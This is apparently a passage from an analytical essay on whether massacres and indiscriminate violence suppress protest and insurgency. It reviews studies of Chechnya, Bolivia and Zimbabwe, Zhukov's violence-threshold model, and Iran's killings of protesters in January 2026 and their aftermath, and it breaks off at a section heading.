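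Mason and Krane applied the model to El Salvador, which was then in a civil war. This single case can illustrate the model but can't show how often it holds. They argued that weak governments like El Salvador's escalated, even though it was self-defeating, because they lacked the money, institutions or political will for reform and had nothing else to try. If so, simply comparing governments that kill indiscriminately with those that don't is misleading, because governments already in trouble will do more indiscriminate killing and also lose more often.

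Stathis Kalyvas argued in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) that selective violence requires names, and that people give names only to a side that can protect them afterwards. An army that visits a village by day and leaves at night therefore gets very few informers, so it tends to punish whoever lives there. Kalyvas concluded that selective violence helps a side consolidate control, and that indiscriminate violence is usually, though not always, counterproductive. In a later article with Matthew Kocher, he argued that people may join a rebellion "not in spite of the risk but in order to better manage it."

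Most researchers agreed that collective punishment increased insurgent violence. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) counted at least a hundred studies and 45 historical cases in Kalyvas's review in which it had done so. But Lyall thought much of this evidence was poor. Researchers had interviewed people who became insurgents after an atrocity, but not people who considered joining and stayed at home. They had also rarely compared attacked villages with similar villages that were not attacked.

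His example was Liakhovo, a Russian village that German tanks destroyed in 1941. Afterwards the number of partisan bands in the region rose from 39 to 74, because German violence had made it too dangerous to gather in large groups and existing bands had split in two. The increase therefore doesn't show that the violence backfired.

### Random shelling in Chechnya

Lyall used the second Chechen war, in southern Russia, to make the missing comparison. Between 2000 and 2005 Russian troops at two bases shelled villages more or less at random. Those at Shali, who fired 71 percent of the strikes, practised what armies call harassment and interdiction, which meant shelling at unpredictable times without any sign of enemy movement. Most of the shelling from the other base, Khankala, was due to accidents and drink. One Russian commander complained that soldiers "get drunk as pigs, lob out a few shells,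 claim combat pay" and start drinking again.

Lyall paired the village hit in each of 159 strikes with a similar village that the guns had not hit. He matched them on ten characteristics, including population, poverty, altitude, the presence of a Russian garrison, and the number of insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps in the 90 days before the strike. He then counted insurgent attacks in both villages over the 90 days after it.

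| | Average attacks, 90 days before | Average attacks, 90 days after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled villages | 2.11 | 1.50 | −0.61 |
| Similar villages, not shelled | 2.15 | 2.05 | −0.10 |

Attacks were falling slightly everywhere, so the effect of the shelling is the difference between the changes in shelled and unshelled villages. This was a reduction of 0.51 attacks, or 24 percent of the earlier rate in the shelled villages. Strikes that killed or wounded people also tended to reduce attacks. Lyall found no rise in attacks in villages within five kilometres of a shelled one, compared with the neighbours of unshelled villages, which suggests that insurgents had not simply moved nearby.

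His explanation is that shelling showed villagers that the insurgents could not protect them, and that people blamed the insurgents for drawing fire. Villagers could then press the fighters to stop, or threaten to side with the government. This is plausible, but the data record attacks, not opinions, so they can't confirm it.

This careful study disproves the rule that indiscriminate violence always produces more attacks. But 90 days is a short time, and Lyall warns against drawing conclusions about who wins a war. If a young man left a shelled village to fight thirty kilometres away, his departure would have counted as evidence that shelling reduced attacks. The 159 strikes killed at least 265 people, fewer than two each on average, so we can learn little from them about the effects of a massacre of hundreds.

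The shelling was also a minor part of a very large operation. Russia had nearly 80,000 soldiers in an area the size of New Jersey, against an insurgency that began with 10,000 to 12,000 fighters, or about seven or eight soldiers for every insurgent. The drunken gunners at Khankala could shell a village safely because tens of thousands of other soldiers were holding the country. The study therefore does not support the claim that a small force could break mass protest.

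### When a massacre helps the protesters

Unarmed protest works differently, because the movement is not competing with the government to punish people. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Stephan argued that repression is more likely to backfire against a movement that stays nonviolent. Shooting unarmed people can divide the elite, cause defections and isolate the government abroad. But a ruler cannot tell from the book's central comparison, between the success rates of nonviolent and violent campaigns, whether a massacre will hurt or help the particular movement he faces.

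In *Explaining political jiu-jitsu*, Sutton, Butcher and Svensson (2014) examined cases from 1989 to 2011 in which governments used extreme violence against unarmed protests, to find what distinguished those that backfired. Protest and defections were more likely to increase where a campaign organisation existed before the killing, but this made no difference to the reaction abroad. Among established campaigns, those with their own media, traditional or online, were more likely to gain both supporters at home and a reaction from other countries.

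The Chenoweth and Stephan data leave out movements crushed at the start, and the finding about organisation makes this gap more serious. The organised movements that remain are the ones most likely to grow after a massacre, so the data make killing look riskier for a ruler than it is on average. The finding fits Andijan, where the crowd had no national organisation behind it. It fits Rabaa badly, because the Muslim Brotherhood was the best-organised movement in Egypt and the massacre still did not bring larger crowds.

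Martin (2026), in *When repression backfires*, gives an example from East Timor under Indonesian occupation. On 12 November 1991, people in the capital, Dili, used a funeral procession to protest against the occupation. Indonesian troops surrounded them and opened fire as they entered the Santa Cruz cemetery, killing many. Foreign journalists were there, and film of the shooting caused an outcry abroad. But Indonesia kept the territory for another eight years, and its dictator had already fallen by the time the East Timorese voted for independence in 1999. A massacre can backfire badly and still leave the government in control of the streets for years.

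Bolivia has a more complete record than most countries. *When Does Lethal Repression Fail?* (Bjork-James, 2024) examined 48 episodes of political conflict there between 1982 and 2019 in which at least three people died. Security forces killed people in 28 of them. Movements that faced deadly repression got what they wanted in 57 to 58 percent of cases, and they did about as well when protesters had also killed soldiers or police. This counts against the idea that only strictly nonviolent movements benefit when repression backfires.

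Bjork-James offers a simpler explanation, that the killing failed to clear the roads. In July 2003, residents of Santa Rosa del Sara, a town of 4,000, blockaded a highway and shut off a gas pipeline. The government sent 130 police officers and 220 soldiers, who seized the pipeline valve. About 1,500 residents then fought them for three hours with sticks and stones. The troops fired live ammunition and killed Luis Zelaya Márquez, but his death made the crowd angrier, and residents took back the valve. The next day the regional government agreed to pay for road repairs and to name the highway after him.

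The force ratio at Santa Rosa was about 1 to 4, more favourable to the government than at Amritsar, even counting Amritsar's whole garrison. The soldiers were willing to shoot, though not to kill on the scale that Dyer did. Three months later soldiers killed 53 civilians in eight days, mostly in El Alto and La Paz, while trying to break up road blockades. Protesters kept rebuilding the blockades, the vice-president distanced himself from the government, and President Gonzalo Sánchez de Lozada resigned and fled on 17 October.

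Repression in Bolivia consistently succeeded in two situations: against guerrillas and paramilitary groups, and during conflicts between polarised political parties. Polarisation may explain Rabaa better than organisation does, since millions of Egyptians had marched against the Brotherhood's president only weeks before, and a massacre causes less outrage if half the country regards the victims as the enemy. But Bolivia was an electoral democracy for nearly all of this period, so its presidents had less freedom to keep killing than a dictator has.

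Bjork-James also reports work by Ronald Francisco on 31 massacres of protesters in undemocratic countries. Even more people joined the protests that followed, but Francisco found that further repression could still deter the new protesters. If this is generally true, the important question for a ruler is whether the government can soon repress protesters again, this time facing a bigger crowd.

### Fear and anger in Zimbabwe

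Killing protesters can deter some people and provoke others to protest, and researchers have looked to emotions to explain the difference. *The Psychology of State Repression* (Young 2018) describes an experiment with 671 opposition supporters in Zimbabwe, where the ruling party had long used violence against its opponents. A randomly chosen group did an exercise that made them mildly afraid, and the rest did a neutral one. The frightened group was much less willing to dissent, both in their answers to hypothetical questions and in their behaviour. Fear also made people more pessimistic about the risks and less willing to take any.

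Because people were assigned to the exercises at random, the result is good evidence that fear itself suppresses dissent. Real repression may not, because it can also make people angry. LeBas and Young (2024), in *Repression and Dissent in Moments of Uncertainty*, tested this in the same country during its 2018 election. They interviewed 928 people, mostly in towns, then called 219 to 242 of them in each of five rounds from July to November. Shortly after the vote, soldiers in Harare shot seven people dead during an opposition protest, and weeks of arrests, beatings and abductions followed.

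People who did not support the ruling party became more willing to protest after repression in their own area, even though they thought protest had become more dangerous. Emotion and loyalty to their own side seem to have outweighed the extra risk. Images of violence on social media had little effect. This may be one reason internet blackouts have a mixed record, since people still know what happened in their own street.

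LeBas and Young measured people's intentions to protest rather than actual protest, because admitting to having marched could have been dangerous. Telling a telephone interviewer that you might protest is much easier than facing soldiers who have just killed seven people. They found no inverted-U relationship between repression and dissent, but they note that most of the repression they studied was mild by historical standards, so their sample has too few severe cases to show what happens when repression is severe.

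The two studies are more compatible than they appear. Fear reduces dissent if nothing else changes, but moderate repression also produces anger and solidarity. To reduce dissent, a ruler would need to frighten people more than he angers them, and neither study shows how much violence that would take.

### Zhukov's violence threshold

Zhukov tried to find the point at which more violence begins to help the side using it. His theory describes an armed conflict between a government and rebels, in which civilians care above all about staying alive. Each side needs food, money, labour and information from civilians, and tries to make supporting its opponent more dangerous than supporting its own side. Civilians lean towards the side whose supporters are more likely to survive.

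The danger each side creates depends on how often it strikes and how often it hits the right people. Zhukov calls violence "a substitute for information." In his example, rebels hit a government supporter with three out of every four bullets, while the government hits a rebel supporter with only one out of four. The government must therefore fire at least three times as many bullets to do as much damage as it suffers.

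The argument can be put in a simple formula. Let *G* be the number of government attacks in a month and *a* the share that hit real rebel supporters. Let *R* be the number of rebel attacks and *b* the share that hit real government supporters. The two sides are level when *G* × *a* = *R* × *b*, or

*G* = *R* × *b*/*a*.

If the rebels could always respond with more attacks, the two sides would go on escalating for ever. But they have limited numbers of men and weapons. If *M* is the most attacks they can manage in a month, the government can break them once it goes beyond

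violence threshold = *M* × *b*/*a*.

Past that point, the rebels lose supporters faster than they can replace them. Civilians see that helping the rebels has become more dangerous than helping the government, and the rebellion falls apart. This can happen even if the government has killed more innocent people than the rebels have, because frightened civilians care most about which side's supporters are dying faster.

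Suppose the rebels can manage 40 attacks a month, and three-quarters of them hit the right people.

| Share of government attacks that hit rebel supporters | Government attacks needed to draw level | Attacks that hit other people |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 120 | 90 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |

A government that can carry out 100 attacks a month fails in the first row and wins in the other two. In the first row, its violence only provokes the rebels because it never reaches the level needed to defeat them. On this view, the government fails because it uses too little violence or knows too little about its enemies.

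The formula also shows why the theory does not transfer easily to protest. An unarmed movement carries out no attacks, so *M* is zero and so is the threshold. Taken literally, the formula implies that any violence would defeat a peaceful crowd, which is false. Protesters put pressure on a government through strikes, splits in the elite and defections, and the theory includes none of these.

#### The data from Chechnya

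Zhukov tested the idea with incident reports from Memorial, a Russian human rights organisation. The reports cover 14 districts of Chechnya for 144 months between 2000 and 2012, or 2,016 district-months. The average district-month had 17 government operations and five rebel attacks. For each district-month, he counted the rebel attacks in the following month.

Governments do not repress at random, so he gave less weight to months in which the level of repression was what local conditions would lead one to expect. He also allowed for permanent differences between districts and for events that affected all of them at once. He then fitted two kinds of curve. The smooth one has the form

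ln(rebel attacks next month) = β₁*T* + β₂*T*² + other factors,

where *T* is the number of government operations this month. If β₁ is positive and β₂ is negative, attacks first rise with repression and then fall. The other curve lets the relationship change abruptly at whatever number of operations best fits the data.

| Government operations in a month | Rebel attacks next month, smooth curve | Rebel attacks next month, curve with a break |
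|---|---|---|
| 0 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 18 | 26 |
| just below 187 | – | 297 |
| just above 187 | – | under 20 |
| 250 | fewer than 1 | under 20 |

Both curves show rebel attacks rising and then falling as operations increase. The estimate that the break comes at 187 operations is much less reliable than this general shape, even for Chechnya. Just below the break, where there are few observations, the model predicts 297 rebel attacks in a month, but no district ever had more than 64. The smooth curve, which fits the district data slightly better, turns down much earlier, at roughly 125 operations judging by the figures in the table.

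The fall at the highest numbers of operations may also have causes other than intimidation. A month with 200 operations in one district is probably a month of unusually heavy fighting, and quieter months tend to follow whatever the government does. The weighting should reduce this problem, but it can adjust only for what the researchers measured. For example, the Russian army may have escalated when it knew it was about to win.

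The count of operations includes arrests and sweeps as well as assassinations, shelling and air strikes. A government could pass the threshold without killing very many people, so the number of deaths cannot be calculated from the number of operations. Zhukov also did not measure how many soldiers took part. But 187 operations a month is about six a day in a single district, eleven times the average, and somebody has to carry out each one. The result is evidence that overwhelming violence can work, but not that a small force could supply it, and the size of the Russian garrison suggests that a small force could not.

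#### The test in 71 countries

Chechnya might have been unusual, since its rebels were fairly isolated and the Russian government faced few restraints. Zhukov therefore repeated the analysis with four datasets of conflict events, which together cover 71 countries from 1989 to 2019. The table shows how often opposition violence first rose and then fell as repression increased.

| Data | Countries | Rise then fall, smooth curve | Rise then fall, curve with a break |
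|---|---|---|---|
| ACLED | 52 | 94% | 96% |
| UCDP-GED | 33 | 85% | 94% |
| PITF | 24 | 60% | 65% |
| SCAD | 35 | 71% | 80% |

In 2 to 12 percent of countries, depending on the data and the curve used, more repression was followed only by more violence. The threshold above which violence fell varied greatly between countries, so a ruler can't tell from other countries how much repression would be enough. Many governments never reach the threshold because they lack the means or are unwilling to continue. Zhukov thinks this is why repression so often looks counterproductive, since most of what researchers observe lies on the rising side of the curve.

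This breadth makes it hard to dismiss the Chechen result as peculiar to one war. But the country estimates adjust less thoroughly for the reasons governments repress. This part of the study also groups rioters and protesters with rebels and militias, who may respond very differently.

Protest can also turn into armed conflict. Rød and Weidmann, in their work on how protest leads to civil war in autocracies, argue that clashes with security forces can make protesters more willing to use force themselves. This happened in Myanmar after 2021. A ruler who shoots at a crowd may create the kind of war that Zhukov studied, and then have to reach a threshold that did not exist when the shooting began.

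### Using information instead of violence

If violence substitutes for information, a government with better information should need less violence. Zhukov tested this by comparing roughly the top tenth of countries by number of secret police agencies at the start of a conflict with the rest. In the smooth curves, repression was purely inflammatory in none of the countries with many agencies and in 4 percent of the others. In the curves with a break, the figures were 9 and 33 percent.

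Countries with many agencies also had lower thresholds, but how much lower depends on the yardstick.

| Median violence threshold | Many secret police agencies | Fewer agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations above average repression, smooth curve | 5.7 | 11.5 |
| Standard deviations above average repression, curve with a break | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| Share of the highest repression recorded, smooth curve | 49% | 51% |
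| Share of the highest repression recorded, curve with a break | 16% | 24% |

Where there are many agencies, the threshold is half as high or less in the first two rows but almost the same in the third. All four comparisons point the same way, which gives the theory some support, but they don't justify saying simply that secret police halve the violence a government needs. The number of agencies is also a crude measure, because a country with one huge and competent secret police force would count as having few.

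Governments may create more secret police agencies when they face stronger enemies. Stronger enemies should raise the threshold, so in that case the real effect of the agencies would be larger than the estimate. A more serious problem is that states with many agencies may be better organised in general, and their armies and courts may produce some of the effect attributed to the agencies.

Information can come from informers or from surveillance such as telephone intercepts, cameras and facial recognition. Informers know their neighbours, but they will not talk until the government can protect them, which usually means it already controls the area. Surveillance depends less on local cooperation and produces far more information, but much of it is noise, and Zhukov does not regard it as a perfect substitute for informers. A camera can show who was in a square, but it is less good at showing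 who persuaded them to come or who will hide them afterwards.

Effective surveillance may reduce killing without making a government less repressive. If people expect to be caught, fewer will act against the government, and it will have fewer people to punish. Repression can therefore be working extremely well in a country with very little visible violence.

Other restrictions may work in the same way. Thresholds were generally higher in countries where people could discuss politics freely, and repression there was more often purely inflammatory. Governments emerging from civil wars tend to have more secret police agencies, allow less free discussion and make it harder to travel abroad. Over 75 percent of the post-war governments that created new secret police agencies were still in place after 50 years, compared with 47 percent of those that did not. Zhukov suggests that some police states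 begin this way, as governments look for ways to stay in power with less killing.

### What dictators' victories cost them

Byman (2016), in *Death Solves All Problems*, describes how authoritarian governments combine these methods against insurgents. He cites a RAND study of insurgencies up to 2010, in which autocracies won 16 of 40 outright, lost 12, and had mostly mixed results in the rest. That record is almost as good as that of democracies and much better than one would expect if brutality always backfired, though autocracies still won outright in fewer than half the cases.

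Byman lists killing as one of several tools of authoritarian governments, which also bribe and blackmail informers, infiltrate rebel groups, censor the news, buy off elites and close roads. During and after the Second World War, the Soviet Union deported about a tenth of the population of the Baltic states, which left the guerrillas there without food and supplies. Deporting people on that scale requires guards, trains and officials to check lists. Shooting is the part of authoritarian counterinsurgency that needs the fewest people and that outsiders notice most.

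Authoritarian counterinsurgency has considerable drawbacks. Authoritarian governments can't trust many of their conscripts to fight an insurgency, so they can use only part of their armies. Obedient machines would help with this, but would do less for the other problems Byman describes, which include corruption that lets rebels buy weapons, politically appointed officers who lack initiative, and bad news that reaches leaders slowly or not at all. A government that has terrorised a region also finds it harder to make peace there.

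Repression may only postpone a revolt. In 1943 and 1944 Stalin deported hundreds of thousands of Chechens and other people from the Caucasus, and Chechnya was fighting Moscow again in the 1990s. Zhukov says this follows from the theory, because a government that wins through coercion has to keep coercing people, and any relaxation gives the next challenger an opening. Byman also warns that repression makes future unrest more likely if the state's control weakens.

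The article's opening example was Bashar al-Assad, a dictator who should have been losing but was still in power. He fell nearly nine years after the article appeared.

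## Iran's killings of January 2026 and their aftermath

In January 2026, Iran's security forces killed thousands of people, most of them in two nights, and the country's largest wave of protest since 1979 collapsed within a week. Governments have seldom killed protesters on this scale, so researchers have had few chances to study the effects. The Shah's fall had left open whether a more ruthless ruler would have survived, and for a few weeks events in Iran suggested that one would have. Then the United States and Israel attacked the country, making it impossible to know how Iranians would have behaved without a war.

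### From the bazaar to the blackout

On 28 December 2025 merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops in protest at inflation and the collapse of the currency. The UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026) collects news and monitoring reports on how the protests spread. Monitors recorded 31 protests on 31 December, 56 the next day and 70 the day after, mostly in small and medium-sized towns. Crowds were soon chanting against the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and the protests eventually reached about 200 towns and cities across all 31 provinces.

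The government at first sounded conciliatory. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that officials should listen to the protesters. But on 3 January Supreme Leader Khamenei, who outranks the president, called for rioters to "be put in their place". The same day a provincial branch of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, said that the period of appeasement was over.

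Security forces were already shooting, and had killed at least 28 protesters and bystanders in 13 cities between 31 December and 3 January, according to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026). The Norway-based group Iran Human Rights had counted 45 dead by 7 January. The protests kept growing, and several funerals turned into demonstrations, as funerals had in 1978.

The protests peaked on 8 January. That evening the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The UN's *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026) cites credible reports that the killing escalated sharply soon afterwards. On 9 January the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses told Iran International, a London-based broadcaster critical of the government, that well before dark there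 were large numbers of armed men in streets that protesters had filled the night before.

Monitors recorded far fewer protests between 11 and 13 January, and only one between 14 and 28 January. The government was back in control by about 19 January. Smaller protests began in western Iran on 16 February, the fortieth day counting 8 January as the first, and at universities on 21 February. The American and Israeli air strikes began on 28 February. They killed Khamenei and the head of the IRGC, and the government shut down the internet again.

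### Counting the dead

Khamenei acknowledged on 17 January that "thousands of people" had died. Beyond that there is little agreement.

On 21 January, the Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, a state body that answers to the Supreme Leader, announced an official death toll of 3,117. It classed 690 of the dead as "rioters". The authorities said the other 2,427 were civilians and security personnel (Al-Monitor, 2026). Pezeshkian's office later published 2,986 names and said it had yet to identify the remaining 131 people. The list did not give the time or place of each death, so outsiders could check very little of it.

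The official categories deserve even less trust than the total, because a protester shot by police could be counted as a victim of the protesters. One witness told the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran that officials threatened to bury bodies in unknown places unless families agreed to say that "terrorists" had killed their relatives. Another said that security forces tried to make families claim that the dead had belonged to the Basij, a militia under IRGC command.

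The Human Rights Activists News Agency (HRANA), a group registered in the United States, counts deaths case by case. According to DW, HRANA verifies them with activists inside Iran, which is slow during a blackout. By 23 February it had confirmed 7,007 deaths: 6,488 adult protesters, 236 children, 207 members of the security forces and 76 people who had taken no part in the protests. It was still reviewing another 11,744 cases.

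Judging by HRANA's earlier numbers, most of its open cases will probably not become confirmed deaths, so the two figures should not be added together to give a toll of nearly 19,000. On 28 January, HRANA had 6,221 confirmed deaths and 17,091 cases under investigation. Over the next four weeks, the number of open cases fell by 5,347, while confirmed deaths rose by only 786. At most about 15 percent of the cases no longer open can have become confirmed deaths, and at that rate the remaining cases would add fewer than 2,000. But HRANA may have dropped cases because they were duplicates or because it couldn't find enough evidence, and those dropped for lack of evidence may still have been real deaths. The confirmed figure is therefore best treated as a minimum.

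Estimates above 30,000 rest on hospital records, leaks and extrapolation. Time magazine reported a count of 30,304 from hospital records gathered by Amir Parasta, a German-Iranian surgeon. It also quoted two senior officials who thought about 30,000 people could have died on 8 and 9 January. But within days other outlets published a lower count from Parasta, 25,654 for the whole period up to 23 January, which is hard to reconcile with his count in Time.

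The Guardian's estimate came from a network of more than 80 medical workers in 12 provinces, who believed officials were registering fewer than one death in ten. Ten times the official toll is about 31,000, so the estimate's accuracy depends on that one-in-ten guess. Iran International first reported 12,000 deaths, citing leaks from the presidential office and the Supreme National Security Council. It later raised this to 36,500, citing IRGC intelligence reports that it did not publish.

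| Source of the count | Deaths | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | official tally, 2,986 with names | little detail to check; pressure on families |
| HRANA | 7,007 confirmed, 11,744 cases under review | individual cases, through activists in Iran | slow, and harder during the blackout |
| Parasta, in Time | 30,304 | hospital records | lower figure from the same doctor for a longer period |
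| Medical network, in the Guardian | over 30,000 | official toll times about ten | the multiplier is a guess |
| Iran International | 12,000, later 36,500 | leaked government reports | unpublished documents |

Hospital counts can also be too low. Security forces raided hospitals and arrested wounded protesters, so some of the injured stayed away and may have died at home.

Even HRANA's minimum is at least seven times the usual estimates for Rabaa, so the government was undoubtedly willing to kill. The risk to each marcher is much harder to estimate. The UN mission refers to millions of people in the streets on 8 January, while Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026) refers to tens of thousands of protesters that month. If only 50,000 people had marched, 7,000 deaths would mean that one in seven died, a much higher rate than at Amritsar, where walls shut the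 crowd in. The larger figure is therefore more plausible. In a crowd of two million, about 1 in 290 people died if there were 7,000 deaths, and about 1 in 67 if there were 30,000.

### The UN mission's findings

The UN mission is a group of independent experts who report to the Human Rights Council. Iran has never let them into the country and had answered only 12 of their 44 letters by March 2026. That month they published preliminary observations on the January killings, which included reports of deaths in at least nine provinces between 8 and 10 January.

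By September the UN fact-finding mission had reached much stronger conclusions. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) summarises its new report, which found that security forces had killed people "on a massive scale in all provinces". At least 221 children died, some as young as two. The authorities arbitrarily detained tens of thousands of people, who faced torture, solitary confinement and denial of legal advice while their families heard nothing about where they were. The authorities executed at least 29 men after summary trials, five of them in public. More than 70 other people, including three boys, were at imminent risk of execution.

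The mission concluded that many of these acts were crimes against humanity. Its standard of proof is "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's. It has also seen footage of apparent protesters burning vehicles and damaging a mosque and a bank. But HRANA confirmed the deaths of more than 30 adult protesters for every member of the security forces who died, so unlike Hama, this was not a battle between two armed sides.

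The finding about "all provinces" weakens one explanation of why massacres work, which is that the protests are confined to one place. Between 2005 and 2025, governments had mostly done best against such protests. Tanzania was a partial exception, and Iran is a much larger one. A government can apparently suppress a nationwide protest by shooting people, at least for a while, but it needs armed men throughout the country to do it.

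### How many men, and from where

The UN mission names four groups that went to protest sites on the night of 8 January: uniformed Basij, plainclothes agents, the IRGC, and the special forces of the national police (FARAJA). The commander of the police special forces later said his men had used no firearms against protesters. *Who was behind Iran's deadly crackdown?* (Sinaiee, 2026) reports that witnesses mostly saw the IRGC.

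Nobody has published a count of these forces. The best evidence of their size is how many places they had to be in at once, since the same men could not have been shooting in Isfahan and Mashhad on the same evening. A hypothetical average of 100 enforcers in each of the 200 towns and cities would total 20,000, and that average is almost certainly too low because the cities include Tehran.

Iran's plans for suppressing an uprising also rely on a large number of people. Kasra Aarabi, an analyst quoted by All Israel News, describes a system that divides the country into 11 areas. In the most serious emergencies, an IRGC headquarters takes command of every force in its area. Checkpoints go up in each district and neighbourhood, including rural ones, and Basij units block the main roads. Aarabi is describing the system rather than what happened in January, but the mission's evidence is consistent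 with his account. Videos from the week after the killings show heavily armed units patrolling in at least four cities, on foot and in vehicles.

None of this gives a force ratio, which may have been quite low. A hundred thousand men facing two million protesters would be outnumbered 20 to 1, about the same as Dyer's whole garrison against the largest estimate of the crowd in the Jallianwala Bagh. So Iran may support the claim that a force can win while heavily outnumbered, but not that a few thousand men could have done this, because they could not have covered the country.

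Some signs suggested that the government was short of men. Around 10 January, bne IntelliNews' *Iranian regime reaching out to the regular army* reported an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. The institute noted that the regular army, the Artesh, has historically had a limited role in putting down unrest, and thought the government would probably not deploy it "unless it absolutely had to". But the UN mission's list of forces at protest sites on 8 January does not include the Artesh, and the protests were collapsing within days, so any shortage did not last long.

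### Reports of foreign militias

In early January, media outside Iran began reporting that the government was bringing in fighters from allied militias abroad. The reported number rose from about 800 Iraqis by 6 January to some 3,000 in buses by the 11th and nearly 5,000 by the 15th, according to an Iraqi source who spoke to CNN. Sinaiee passes on information obtained by Iran International that Iraqi, Afghan and Pakistani units did a significant share of the killing, but the same article describes the reports of their deployment as unconfirmed. A witness in Karaj, near Tehran, heard members of the security forces speaking Arabic, which suggests they may have been foreign, although some Iranians speak Arabic too.

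Iran International suggested that the government may have used the fighters because it feared its own police would refuse to attack ordinary people, or because it did not have enough men for more than 100 cities. The reported numbers fit the second motive badly, since 5,000 fighters spread over 200 towns would be 25 in each. They could have made a difference only if the government had concentrated them in a few places.

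Doubts about the loyalty of Iranian forces are a better explanation for recruiting foreigners, though an unproven one. Foreigners have no relatives in the crowd, and witnesses at Andijan suspected that troops were sent in from outside the region for a similar reason. The timing suggests that the recruitment was a precaution, since the first reports of it in Iraq date from 2 January, six days before the largest crowds. No large Iranian unit is known to have changed sides at any point.

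The IRGC has looked for men unusually willing to use violence before. During the protests of 2009 it organised 5,000 criminals into three battalions, according to Hossein Hamedani, an IRGC commander, who said "we must bring in those who are used to knives and blades". One man told a reporter that the IRGC did something similar in January 2026. He said it had freed him from detention in return for his cooperation, and on 7 January ordered him to report the next morning. There, he said, he and about 50 to 60 men in all received weapons, and part of their job was to pick out and kill people who seemed to be leading the protests. If he is telling the truth, some of the violence was selective, and the IRGC needed men inside the crowd to choose the victims.

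It is also possible that the government used foreign fighters, if they came, because they were experienced and available, rather than because it lacked men or doubted their loyalty. The Quds Force, the IRGC's foreign operations branch, had worked with such units for years in Syria.

A ruler who hires foreigners to shoot his own people wants much the same thing he would get from machines, which is obedient shooters with no ties to the crowd. If the reports are true, the Iranian government wanted such shooters enough to bring them in from abroad. But even by the highest of these estimates, the foreigners would only have supplemented a much larger Iranian force.

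### What ended the protests

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| What the government did | When | State of the protests |
|---|---|---|
| Killed dozens of people | 31 December to 7 January | growing |
| Imposed the blackout and killed thousands | from the evening of 8 January | at their peak, then collapsing |
| Sent out armed patrols and imposed curfews | after 8–9 January | small, then almost none |
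| Made most of about 42,000 arrests | between 7 and 28 January | mostly over by the 14th |
| Executed protesters | from March | war under way |

The executions came far too late to have ended the January protests, and most of the arrests probably did too. HRANA had counted about 2,000 arrests by 6 January and 42,324 by 28 January. Nobody has dated all the arrests in between, but the journalist Parisa Hafezi describes plainclothes forces rounding up thousands of people after the government had already crushed the unrest, to deter further protests.

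The effect of the blackout is harder to separate from that of the killing because the two began within hours of each other. The blackout may have helped end the protests by hiding from people that others were still protesting elsewhere. But it also hid how many people the government had killed in other cities, which should have made them less afraid. Blackouts in Bangladesh and Myanmar did not end the protests there, and the Iranian blackout did not keep people at home on the night it began.

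The internet shutdown distorted the evidence. Monitors count protests largely from videos, and on 17 January Iran's internet traffic was still at about 2 percent of its normal level, so they would have recorded fewer protests even if the number had stayed the same. The collapse in protests was probably real, though, because people could phone abroad again from 13 January, and large crowds would have been hard to hide for long after that.

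The killing is therefore the most likely cause of the protests' sudden collapse, but it coincided with a massive show of force. People who stayed at home on 11 January may have been deterred by the shooting on the 8th or by the patrols outside. Amnesty International (2026) reports night curfews and a ban on gatherings in the weeks that followed, which suggests that the government did not rely on the memory of the shooting alone.

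The fortnight seems to fit a violence threshold, since dozens of deaths did not stop the protests and thousands apparently did. The case is useful because most earlier evidence came from civil wars. But a threshold somewhere between 45 and 7,000 deaths is too imprecise to show how much killing would be enough. The blackout and the extra troops also arrived at the same time as the extra violence, so the killing alone may not explain why the protests stopped.

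The government also tried to stop mourning from leading to more protest. After 10 January it forbade many families to hold funerals, severely restricted other funerals, and made some families pay large sums for the bodies. These measures required officials at morgues, men at cemeteries and people who knew where the families lived. In 1978, each killing had led to another protest forty days later, when people gathered to mourn. If the government was trying to break that cycle, the protests of 16 February suggest it did not entirely succeed, though they were much smaller than the January ones.

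### Arrests, trials and executions

By 28 January HRANA had also recorded 11,026 people summoned for questioning and 261 broadcasts of forced confessions. Al-Monitor reported that detainees overflowed into warehouses and other improvised sites. A resident of north-western Iran quoted by The Jerusalem Post said plainclothes men stormed the family home, arrested the resident's brother and cousin, and took every laptop and mobile phone. This second stage of arrests and summonses depended on names and addresses, whereas the shooting in January had required little information about most of its victims.

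Foreign pressure seems to have held back the executions at first. The UK government bulletin cites reports that courts had sentenced more than 800 protesters to death and that the authorities halted the executions after American threats to intervene. Executions of protesters began in March, after the United States had attacked. A threat may be less of a deterrent once it has been carried out, though the new Iranian leadership could also have changed its mind for other reasons.

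On 23 July the UN mission called on Iran to stop all executions immediately, as the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *UN Fact-Finding Mission Urgently Calls on Iran to Immediately Halt Executions* (2026) reports. The executions continued, and by early October Iran Human Rights had counted at least 34 people executed since March over the January protests, according to International Business Times' *Iran Has Executed Dozens Of January Protesters* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Iran’s execution drive intensifies as war provides cover for repression* (2026) links the executions to an effort to spread fear while the world was paying attention to the war.

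Thirty-four cases are very few compared with the January toll, but state media repeat each one. Reuters interviewed more than 75 human rights experts, lawyers and ordinary Iranians, and described endless confessions, re-enactments of alleged crimes and news of executions on television and online. According to Reuters, "many Iranians say it's working" because people who might have protested are paralysed with fear.

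Reuters also describes individual cases. In March investigators summoned a 21-year-old student who had filmed protests in his home town and accused him of taking part in the killing of an official. Intelligence officers threatened to arrest the mother of a woman in Istanbul over her daughter's Instagram posts, and kept visiting the family home. Security forces dragged a 15-year-old boy out of bed, and he next appeared blindfolded in a video confession.

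These interviews are good evidence that many people are afraid. They can't show how many Iranians would protest if the arrests and executions stopped, and the people who spoke to Reuters are not a random sample. They also don't show that the fear comes mainly from the two nights in January, since the government had added to it over the following nine months.

### How the war confuses the evidence

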